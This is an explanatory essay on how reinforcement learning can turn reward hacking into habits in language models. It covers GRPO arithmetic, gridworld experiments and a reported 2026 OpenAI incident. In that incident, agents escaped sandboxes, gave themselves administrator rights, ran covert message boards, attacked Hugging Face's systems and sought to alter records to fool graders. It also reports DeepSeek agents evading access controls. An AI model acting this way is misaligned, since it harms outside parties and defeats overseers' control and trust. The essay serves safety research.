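# Unconstrained exploration in AI training and the dangerous capabilities it may leave behind

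## What is exploration in training, and what is the dispute about?

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and picks up most of its knowledge of the world. Later stages make it useful. One of these is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Exploration is the variety of strategies the model tries during RL. A model that is free to try anything will sometimes find a strategy that nobody wanted, such as cheating on a test or getting round a restriction. If that strategy scores well, training strengthens it like any other. The dispute is over how much this matters and when developers should deal with it.

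### One task, from attempt to update

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the RL training business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task, fixing a bug. The model receives a code repository in which some automatic tests fail, and a prompt telling it to make them pass. The repository, the tools, the computer system they run on and the scoring program together form the environment. In one complete attempt, called a rollout, the model reads files, reasons in writing (its chain of thought), edits the code and submits the result. A grader then scores the rollout. Here the grader is a program that runs the tests, but for other tasks it may be a person or a second model. The score is the reward, say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the published recipe for a Chinese reasoning model, describes much the same design.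 The developers ran the model's code against a preset suite of tests, and gave equal weight to a second reward for putting the answer in the required format.

Training changes a language model's policy, which is the probability it gives each possible continuation of a prompt and the text so far. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes the aim as maximising the expected reward of the policy's answers. The goal is to find the model parameters θ that make R(o), the reward for an output o, as high as possible on average across the training prompts and the outputs the policy is likely to give.

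Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at the bug and three pass the tests. The software makes the steps in those three more likely and the steps in the other 61 less likely. Suppose also that two of the three repaired the bug and the third edited the test file so that the tests could no longer fail. Unless the grader checks how an attempt passed, all three earn a reward of 1, and the update strengthens the edit to the test file as much as it strengthens the repairs.

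### Why RL cannot do without exploration

Training cannot reinforce a strategy that never appears in a rollout (one attempt at a task). *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) shows from the formula of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, that the update is zero when every rollout in a group gets zero reward, because GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others. The same happens when every rollout succeeds. Builders of environments therefore look for tasks that the model solves occasionally. Several told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

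Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) deliberately set up this barrier in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a small model a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each and asked it for the path to a particular endpoint. The model never found the path, and neither plain RL nor three methods meant to credit partial progress or encourage varied attempts helped. When they mixed in easier graphs, with five arms of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones. Graphs with only two arms didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop. So a model that never tries something at one point in training may try it later, after practice on easier tasks, and there is no obvious reason this would apply to honest search but not to shortcuts.

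Commercial and scientific incentives favour more exploration. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that RL will not reach its potential in language models unless developers deliberately reward novel and diverse behaviour. Proposals to narrow exploration for safety go against these incentives.

### The boat race

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and an exploit is a particular way of doing so. A standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. The developers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time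 they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

In CoastRunners, going round in a circle earned reward and was the best policy available, so the agent had not malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) points out that the targets were intermediate rewards, which make a task easier to learn but can change which policy is best. Designers can avoid this by using potential-based rewards, where the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so that going round in a circle earns nothing overall.

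### Harm along the way, and what the model keeps

"Unsafe exploration" has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with the present one. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with harm an agent does while exploring. To learn, an agent must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not understand, and outside a video game some of those consequences cannot be undone. A robot helicopter may fly into the ground. An agent running a power grid has more ways to fail than its designers could list in advance. The remedies they discussed included practice in simulators, demonstrations by experts, human checks on risky actions, and limits that keep the agent where it can recover from even its worst action. *Parenting* (2019) also uses the term for dangerous actions during trial and error, and lists reward hacking as a separate problem.

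The present dispute is about what the agent retains after exploring. A helicopter that crashes in simulation breaks nothing, so simulation goes a long way towards solving the problem that Amodei and colleagues had in mind. But whatever the policy learned in simulation is still in its parameters when it flies a real helicopter. During training, language models do much of their practical work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what their actions can affect. A perfect sandbox would prevent harm during training but would not affect what the model retains afterwards.

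OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both problems appeared together in the summer of 2026. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents had earlier caused harm along the way by knocking out one of OpenAI's own internal services. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that attempts to search for hidden files, look for grading code and probe the system had grown more frequent, and that training had reinforced them. It illustrated the point with its old boat example. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later. That caution is right, because a rising rate in training does not by itself establish a cause.

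### Ability and tendency

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "dangerous" for two different properties of a model, its abilities and its tendencies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define an ability as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. Its tendencies, or propensities, are what it is inclined to do. They give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in building a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

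The boat agent could already turn in a circle, and training gave it a tendency to do so instead of racing. Similarly, a coding model that learns to edit a test file could already edit files. The more alarming worry is that training can also add abilities. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the blogger uberdavid argues that each flaw in a training environment gives a model practice in finding and violating the assumptions a system's designers made, which is also how a hacker works. On this view, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, owed its skill at breaking into software largely to reward hacking on coding tasks. The blogger calls this "informed speculation". Anthropic has not confirmed how the model was trained, and no experiment in the post tests the hypothesis.

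The distinction between a tendency and an ability matters for remedies. Developers can try to train away a bad tendency and leave the rest of the model as it was. But an ability remains available to anyone who can get past the model's refusals, which may be a great many people if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and retrain its parameters. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, accepts that ability alone creates a risk but calls it a risk "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is reassuring only if the person giving the instructions means well.

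Testers have to measure a model's abilities and tendencies separately, and tendencies are harder to pin down. *VirtualCrime* (2026) put models into simulated criminal scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at carrying out their moves but differed widely in their tendency to do excessive harm. When questioned afterwards, both refused at high rates, so an auditor who relied on the interview could not have told them apart. Tendencies can also disguise ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that traits such as risk aversion predictably change how well otherwise similar systems perform. This is why testers use elicitation, which means prompting or training a model until a test shows its full ability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of a coding model, warns that unsafe tendencies can emerge without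 explicit training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for tests of both abilities and tendencies, and acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### Three positions

One camp wants to constrain exploration and data at the source, because a filter or a refusal has to work every time, while a capability the model never learned needs no safeguard. NIST, the US standards institute, holds developers responsible for designing training tasks so that models do not settle on unintended solutions. For a similar reason, DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training after seeing that they were prone to reward hacking at scale. Since its incident, OpenAI has been extending graders that score how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken. Data filtering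 applies the same principle to pretraining by removing chosen material before the model sees it. The difficulty is deciding which exploration to constrain. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that finding a hidden shortcut is often exactly what one wants from an intelligent agent, and that OpenAI cannot easily ensure that every task has a legitimate solution at the scale of its training runs.

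Others would let models learn widely and contain them afterwards, because useful and dangerous skills overlap. Their best example is Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic used it to help secure critical software. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, which came from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, there may be no single exploit or document that a developer could have removed from training to prevent them. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute also regards such abilities as a security risk that could considerably strengthen defence as well. There is some evidence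 that containment works. OpenAI reran the kind of test that led to its incident with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, and found that they could reduce the model's propensity to attack outside systems by more than 99%. These experiments were preliminary, though, and OpenAI had not used the protections in the tests that went wrong.

A newer proposal leaves the model's actions unrestricted and tries to shape how the model understands them. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, separate exploration of actions from exploration of motivations, meaning high-level features of the model that influence how it generalises, not felt desires. A model that is nice and a model that is deceptively nice can behave identically in training, so the reward barely constrains which of them emerges. If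 a high-scoring action is blocked, training favours ways round the block. Changing what the action means to the model doesn't reduce its reward, and so should meet less resistance. The main method is inoculation prompting, which, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it, rewrites the training prompt to justify the unwanted behaviour explicitly, so that the model associates the behaviour with that prompt and not with ordinary use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every rollout while the training prompt contained an added line of this sort, and almost never once the researchers removed it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models told in training that hacking was acceptable scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack. Teaching the same belief through invented documents gave no such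 protection, even though the model professed the belief. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that training might produce a model that maintains a story of good intentions while something else drives its behaviour. The method also changes only the model's tendency to exploit the loophole, not its ability to do so.

### What has to be true

For unconstrained exploration to leave behind a danger that could have been avoided, and that later safeguards (refusal training, filters on requests, monitors) then fail to hold back, several claims must all be right:

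1. Real training environments contain exploits, and models find them.
2. Reward turns a chance find into a habit.
3. Training adds something dangerous that was not there before, whether an ability or a tendency.
4. What the model has learned carries over from the training task to other situations.
5. Developers could have prevented this, by constraining exploration or filtering data, without giving up too much of what makes the model useful.
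6. Later safeguards do not reliably contain the result.

The claims are separate, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. A laboratory may catch its models cheating in thousands of rollouts without showing that they gained any new ability. If RL mostly brings out abilities that pretraining already supplied, narrowing exploration will do little to remove them, though it could still determine whether the model tends to use them.

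## How does training turn a chance exploit into a habit?

An exploit that appears in one rollout in many thousands is an accident. It becomes a habit if it appears often enough, and shifts the model enough each time, for the shifts to add up. Both the frequency and the size of the shifts depend on how the training algorithm calculates updates and on what other behavior could have earned reward on the same task.

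### One update, step by step

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and DeepSeek later used it to train its R1 models. One update goes like this:

1. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16.
2. The grader gives each rollout a reward r.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that rollout did than the rest of its group: A = (r − μ) / σ, where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation.
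4. The software adjusts the model so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the harder the push.

Two mechanisms limit the change. A clipping rule removes the benefit of moving a token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not keep the model close to its starting point.

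Suppose a model cannot solve a task honestly, and 15 of its 16 rollouts fail and score 0, while one uses an exploit and scores 1. The mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(1 × 15)/16, or about 0.242. The exploit's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.87, and each failure's advantage is (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about −0.26. If eight of the 16 rollouts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 1.

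Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of the whole update for a task is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of its rollouts' rewards. One success in 16 rollouts therefore moves the model about half as much as an even split does (0.242 against 0.5). But all of the positive push goes to that one rollout, and every token in it gets the same advantage, 3.87. If the rollout contained a page of reasoning, a failed repair, a search through the files and then the edit that fooled the grader, training strengthens the search along with the edit.

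Dividing by σ is optional and disputed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified it as a bias that gives extra weight to tasks the model almost always fails or almost always passes. Without the division, the exploit's advantage in the example would be 0.94. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks a lone success's advantage nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 tasks, each with a one-parameter policy in place of a language model. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of tasks to 99%, compared with 88% without the division. The division would help a rare exploit as much as a rare honest success.

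*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO underestimates the advantage of successes on hard tasks, so finding an exploit once still reinforces it less than its rarity would justify. If the model tries an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts, the exploit's exact advantage would be about 100, but no rollout in a group of 16 can get more than 3.87. The model therefore usually has to find an exploit repeatedly before it becomes a habit.

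### How often a rare exploit turns up

Large training runs include so many rollouts, or attempts at a task, that even a rare exploit can occur repeatedly. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts will turn up about 16 times on average in 160,000, and the chance that it never appears is about one in nine million. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by RL alone, went through 512 rollouts a step, so 160,000 rollouts would take about 313 of its 10,400 steps. This assumes that every task offers the exploit. If only one task in a hundred does, the exploit would turn up about five times on average in the entire run.

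Rewarding an exploit makes the model use it more often. When one rollout in 10,000 uses the exploit, about one group of rollouts in 600 contains it. At 1 percent, about 15 percent of groups do, and at 10 percent more than 80 percent do, so each increase makes the next one easier. *Shallow Beliefs* recorded this increase in a model trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and with hints about the exploits in its prompt. The runs that learned to exploit the tests reached a rate of about 100 percent within 24 steps, while others never learned to. Once every rollout in a group uses the exploit, the advantages fall to nearly zero and the updates stop, so nothing pushes the model back toward honest solutions. Even if an honest solution appeared and passed, it would score the same 1 as the exploits, and training would not favor it.

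How often a model cheats at the start of RL depends heavily on its earlier training. In *Countdown-Code*, an arithmetic game in which models could tamper with either the problem or the checking program, only two of eight models learned to cheat through RL alone. The models that had resisted were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. About 1.2 percent of these examples cheated, but the filter missed them because it kept whatever passed the tests. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first. During RL, two of them reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent, though Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. The examples also seem to have influenced the choice of exploit. A model fine-tuned on them disabled the check, whereas a model that learned to cheat through RL alone changed the target number to one it could reach.

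A model may not discover an exploit even when a loophole is open. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reports that reward hacking was harder to produce through RL than expected. Qwen models learned it very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. Yet *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* presents three environments in which a small Qwen model learns to cheat, including a coding task where it overwrites tests and a medical chat where it flatters the user. The environment appears to matter as much as the model family.

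Developers would like to know how often an exploit occurs before the rate climbs, but rare events are hard to measure. EleutherAI also tried to estimate this rate by starting the model off with reasoning that tends to lead to an exploit. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a developer who trusted one could mistake a one-in-10,000 exploit for a one-in-a-million one.

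### Tasks with no honest solution

Training reinforces an exploit less when the model can also solve the task honestly. Suppose that eight of 16 rollouts solve the task honestly, one uses an exploit and seven fail. The exploit's advantage is then 0.88, instead of the 3.87 it would have if it were the only rollout rewarded. Each of the eight honest solutions also gets 0.88, so the group as a whole pushes the model mostly towards honest work.

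On a broken or impossible task, only the exploit earns any reward. The 160,000 rollouts make 10,000 groups of 16. In roughly 9,984 of these groups, every rollout fails and the update is zero. The other 16 or so all reinforce the exploit. A common refinement strengthens this effect. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, discards groups in which all rollouts get the same score and samples more to replace them. This saves computing time on ordinary tasks, but it means that an impossible task enters the update only when a rollout has exploited it.

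Tasks that leak their answers or can't be solved honestly are common enough to matter. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on RL with collective rewards, describes 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during a single run. Some public environments leaked the answer, for instance through the names of hidden tests or a project's version history, which made a shortcut easier to find. Others included tasks with no honest solution that could compete with a shortcut. One had problems with empty descriptions, and another lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

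Models also seem more likely to cheat on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with exploits available in each. The rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and puzzles. The tests used finished models, so they do not show what happens in training, but they suggest that a model is most likely to try an exploit on the tasks where the exploit would be rewarded most. The stronger model that produced the *Countdown-Code* examples also cheated occasionally when it could not find a correct answer.

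Researchers sometimes deliberately build impossible tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured cheating with copies of coding tasks in which the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by using an exploit or writing code specifically to satisfy those tests. In ordinary training, nobody has labelled the impossible tasks, and scores alone don't identify them. A broken task that the model exploits once in 64 rollouts gets the same score as a hard task that it solves once in 64. Builders of environments told Barber and Denain that they look for exactly this success rate.

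### Temperature and entropy

Sampling temperature is one of the two main controls developers have over how varied the rollouts are, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature T, the software first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, and a temperature below 1 makes them even less likely.

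Small changes in sampling temperature can greatly affect how often a model finds an exploit that needs several unlikely choices. Suppose the exploit needs two such choices, and each has a probability of 1 percent, against 99 percent for the usual choice. At temperature 1, the model makes both choices about once in 10,000 rollouts. At 1.5 it makes them about once in 500, and at 0.7 about once in 500,000. Over 160,000 rollouts, the model would find the exploit about 320 times at 1.5 and most likely never at 0.7.

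Real rollouts run to thousands of tokens, and temperature affects every token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that a high temperature brings diversity but also nonsensical tokens and hallucinations. DeepSeek sampled at temperature 1 in R1's first RL stage and lowered it to 0.7 in the second because higher settings produced incoherent text. A temperature high enough to garble text does little to help a model find an exploit that needs forty lines of working code.

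The other control is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and is zero when the model is certain. The bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the training objective, so training favours a more even spread. Without intervention, entropy tends to collapse during RL. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantage, so reinforcement itself narrows exploration. According to work reviewed in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), raising the temperature only delays the collapse. Increasing entropy directly can raise it too far. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports an "entropy explosion" that destabilised the model.

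As training narrows the range of solutions a model tries, a model that has settled on an exploit becomes less likely to return to honest work. This narrowing also makes a model that has settled on honest solutions less likely to stumble on an exploit later.

### Settling too soon

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied the trap directly in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017, into text for language models. The agent trains on an observed reward. A hidden reward, which training never uses, measures what the designers wanted. The prompt gives the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but not the goal.

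They ran GRPO on four of the puzzles with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In two puzzles the observed and hidden rewards can differ:

- **Boat Race** gives observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward tracks progress round the circuit.
- **Absent Supervisor** has a short route to the goal across a forbidden tile. The agent loses observed reward for using it only when a supervisor is present.

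Before RL, all the models scored near the minimum on both measures. After RL, the two larger models scored much higher on the observed measure than on the hidden one.

| Puzzle and model | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
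| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |

The 7B figures for Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs (the third stalled), and the 14B runs stopped before fully converging. Hidden performance rose in every row of Çağatan and Zhao's figures, although they write that RL failed to improve it, and RL created the gap between the two scores.

In Boat Race the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. A much larger model that completed laps without any of this training earned about 24 points of observed reward, slightly more than the 22 that the exploit earned, so reward alone does not explain the habit. The trained models found the exploit at once and never tried a lap, so GRPO had no lap to compare it with. Using groups of only four rollouts probably made this problem worse. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to the models' initial competence: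 a language model can read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward, which cuts short the exploration that might have led it around the track.

The models in Boat Race failed because they explored too little, which complicates the worry about unconstrained exploration. Restricting them to fewer strategies would not have helped them find the lap, unless the restriction happened to rule out the exploit.

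Attempts to fix the problem mostly failed. Larger models fell into the same patterns. A variant of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps made no difference, and neither did showing the model its last ten moves instead of two. A prompt encouraging exploration delayed the unsafe route in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and one of 0.1 made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that such a bonus varies individual tokens, whereas the models needed to commit to a different route for many moves.

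However, Absent Supervisor is a poor test of whether more exploration would help. When the supervisor is away, the forbidden route earns more observed reward than the safe one, so a model that had tried every route would still learn to take it. Models given the exploration prompt explored more at first, then settled on the forbidden route once they had found it. Boat Race would be a better test because a lap earns at least as much reward as the exploit, but the only remedies reported for it are larger models and the entropy bonus.

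Results were mixed on the two puzzles without a hidden reward. In one, models learned to cope with moved obstacles. In the other, Island Navigation, each move subtracts a point and stepping into water ends the game. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because failing quickly scored better than wandering. One 14B run learned to reach the goal, but others did not. GRPO reinforces the best rollout in each group even when all of them fail, so a task that is too hard for the model can teach a bad habit even if it contains no exploit.

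Whether wider exploration helps therefore depends on how much reward the honest solution earns. In Boat Race, it could lead the model to complete a lap, which training could then reinforce. On an impossible coding task, it would only help the model find the exploit sooner, so developers need to repair the task or, as some try, penalise the unsafe rollout.

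## What has been found in real training runs?

Most of the evidence on how exploits become established in training comes from small models that researchers trained on purpose-built tasks. Large commercial runs are harder to study because only the developer can search them, and developers seldom publish what they find. OpenAI did publish a good deal after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company searched that model's training for the source of the behaviour.

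### OpenAI's search of its own runs

OpenAI used automated monitors to review the chain of thought, actions and final outputs in millions of past rollouts. It had first adjusted the monitors to catch more of the kinds of behaviour that led to the incident.

Cheating rose over the runs that contributed to the research model. Most of it was mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, but some took more skill. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could only send inputs to the library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw in this set-up, got hold of the original program and copied it into its submission. In the chain of thought OpenAI quotes, the agent briefly doubted whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." The grader gave the submission a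 high reward.

Out-of-bounds probing of the computer system also rose, and was especially common when tools or internet access the agent expected were missing or broken. One agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, found a way to give itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned a positive reward. An agent that had reported the problem and stopped would presumably have earned nothing.

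The social media task is a real example of the broken tasks described in the previous section, where only an exploit can earn reward. The library task could presumably be done honestly with a lot more work, so repairing broken tasks would have removed the exploit in the social media task but not the one in the library task.

OpenAI charts the rise in probing over part of one run but doesn't discuss how common probing was in absolute terms. Some of the rise may have causes other than reward. A model becomes more skilled during training, so attempts that would once have failed at the first step may get further. The mix of tasks may also change. But OpenAI found individual rollouts in which probing earned reward, so reward probably contributed to the rise, though nobody knows how much.

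### Notes between agents

OpenAI trains some of its models to divide work among several agents, which exchange messages through a collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found other ways to communicate. Typically, one agent left a note in shared storage, as a memory aid or to test the system. A second agent found the note, inferred that other agents were working and began using the same place to collaborate. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from training with the official tool, where working together leads to higher reward. Training then reinforced the improvised collaboration too.

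In the contributing run that OpenAI examined, the monitors recorded a roughly flat overall rate of unauthorised communication but a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

The shared notes began with tasks that the agents could not complete. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet from documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. The agent kept trying for a long time, tried to get round the restriction through an internal service that supplied software packages, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database that it also could not reach, and used the same service to leave a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents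 soon found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using it to share ways of reaching the internet.

OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents with internet access they should not have had. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced a security alert to the board in June and decided the evaluation under way did not need to stop. The people leading the response in early July did not know what the board was or why it mattered. They repaired the service, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed.

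Within days the agents had built a new board by a different method. The research model had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were open, so it may have picked up the idea then. OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea more obvious to the model by reinforcing the use of such channels. The agents could also have arrived at it more simply, because their package service did not keep users' activity separate and an agent looking for a way to cheat could notice traces of the others there.

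### Tasks that no model had solved

The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass, the model has to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. These 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

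Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. If the estimate is right, models had already produced correct answers to some of these tasks, presumably by another route.

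METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released to the public. That split would point to a stronger tendency in the research model only if OpenAI had launched the two in similar numbers, but it does show that the behaviour was not confined to one experimental model.

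Time mattered as well as difficulty. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, to measure their full ability. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer one could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

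This is a case of reward-seeking, which means choosing behaviour by what the model believes its grader rewards. The July behaviour differs from a simple habit, in which a model repeats an action that was rewarded before, because the agents had a belief about the grader and planned around it for days. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in altering those records. In the cases METR saw, the stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, never a person. OpenAI quotes some agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

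### A rare combination of events?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The factors it names are impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goals.

This is partly right. The agents needed several previously unknown flaws in other companies' software to get as far as they did, and most cheating in OpenAI's training was only looking up answers. But impossible tasks are common in large runs, and developers train for persistence because valuable work takes a long time. The messages also grew out of the other two conditions. In both May and July, the agent that started the exchange had a task it could not do and plenty of time left. If agents in that position tend to look for help wherever they can find it, the same combination will occur again.

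Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, suspects that the main explanation for what went wrong in May is that a model was in training at the time. An agent that gets round a restriction during an evaluation spoils a measurement, but doing so during training may also change the model.

OpenAI is the only source for what happened in training. METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions with the company before they began, and how the behaviour had arisen in training was not one of them. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it removed some of the context about how the research model was trained. Several OpenAI researchers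 told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but this account also comes from the company.

METR's own findings also need some caution. The records were so long that METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of them. The investigators found that these copies made errors and sometimes interpreted the agents' behavior too charitably.

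Outsiders have good evidence of what the agents did in July, but no independent evidence of what training had taught them. The best test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the broken and exploitable tasks and one without, and compare how they behave on ExploitGym, but OpenAI does not describe such an experiment.

### Other developers' runs

DeepSeek has had similar trouble. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system that runs the company's agent sandboxes, drawing on training and evaluation for its models from V3.2 to V4.1. Agents searched the platform's own files for leftover answers, tried to forge requests from users, and looked outside the sandbox for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write.

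DeepSeek responded by restricting which files and channels the agents could reach. One agent, still looking for the answer, tried to get round the new restrictions and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. DeepSeek describes its access controls as only a partial remedy and warns that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended.

DeepSeek also reports damage unrelated to cheating. One agent crashed a machine by running a text search over all of it. Another started a command that prints without end, and the system saved tens of gigabytes of output. These are accidents of the older "unsafe exploration" kind. An alarm that reacts only to damage would not distinguish them from an attempt to steal an answer, which a developer needs to do before deciding what to change in training.

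DeepSeek gives no rates, does not separate training from evaluation, and does not report whether the behaviour increased. Its account supports the claim that models find exploits in real environments, but adds little on whether reward made them use exploits habitually. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing before release. These disclosures support the same claim, but they also add little on the role of reward. Four developers have now reported agents acting outside their permitted limits, but only OpenAI has published a search of past training for the cause.

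### The ROME agent

In all these cases, the agents were working toward an answer or a better score. But ROME, an agent model trained on Alibaba Cloud servers, took actions with no evident connection to its tasks. The model's technical report, *Let It Flow*, is the primary source for this story, which has since spread widely.

 

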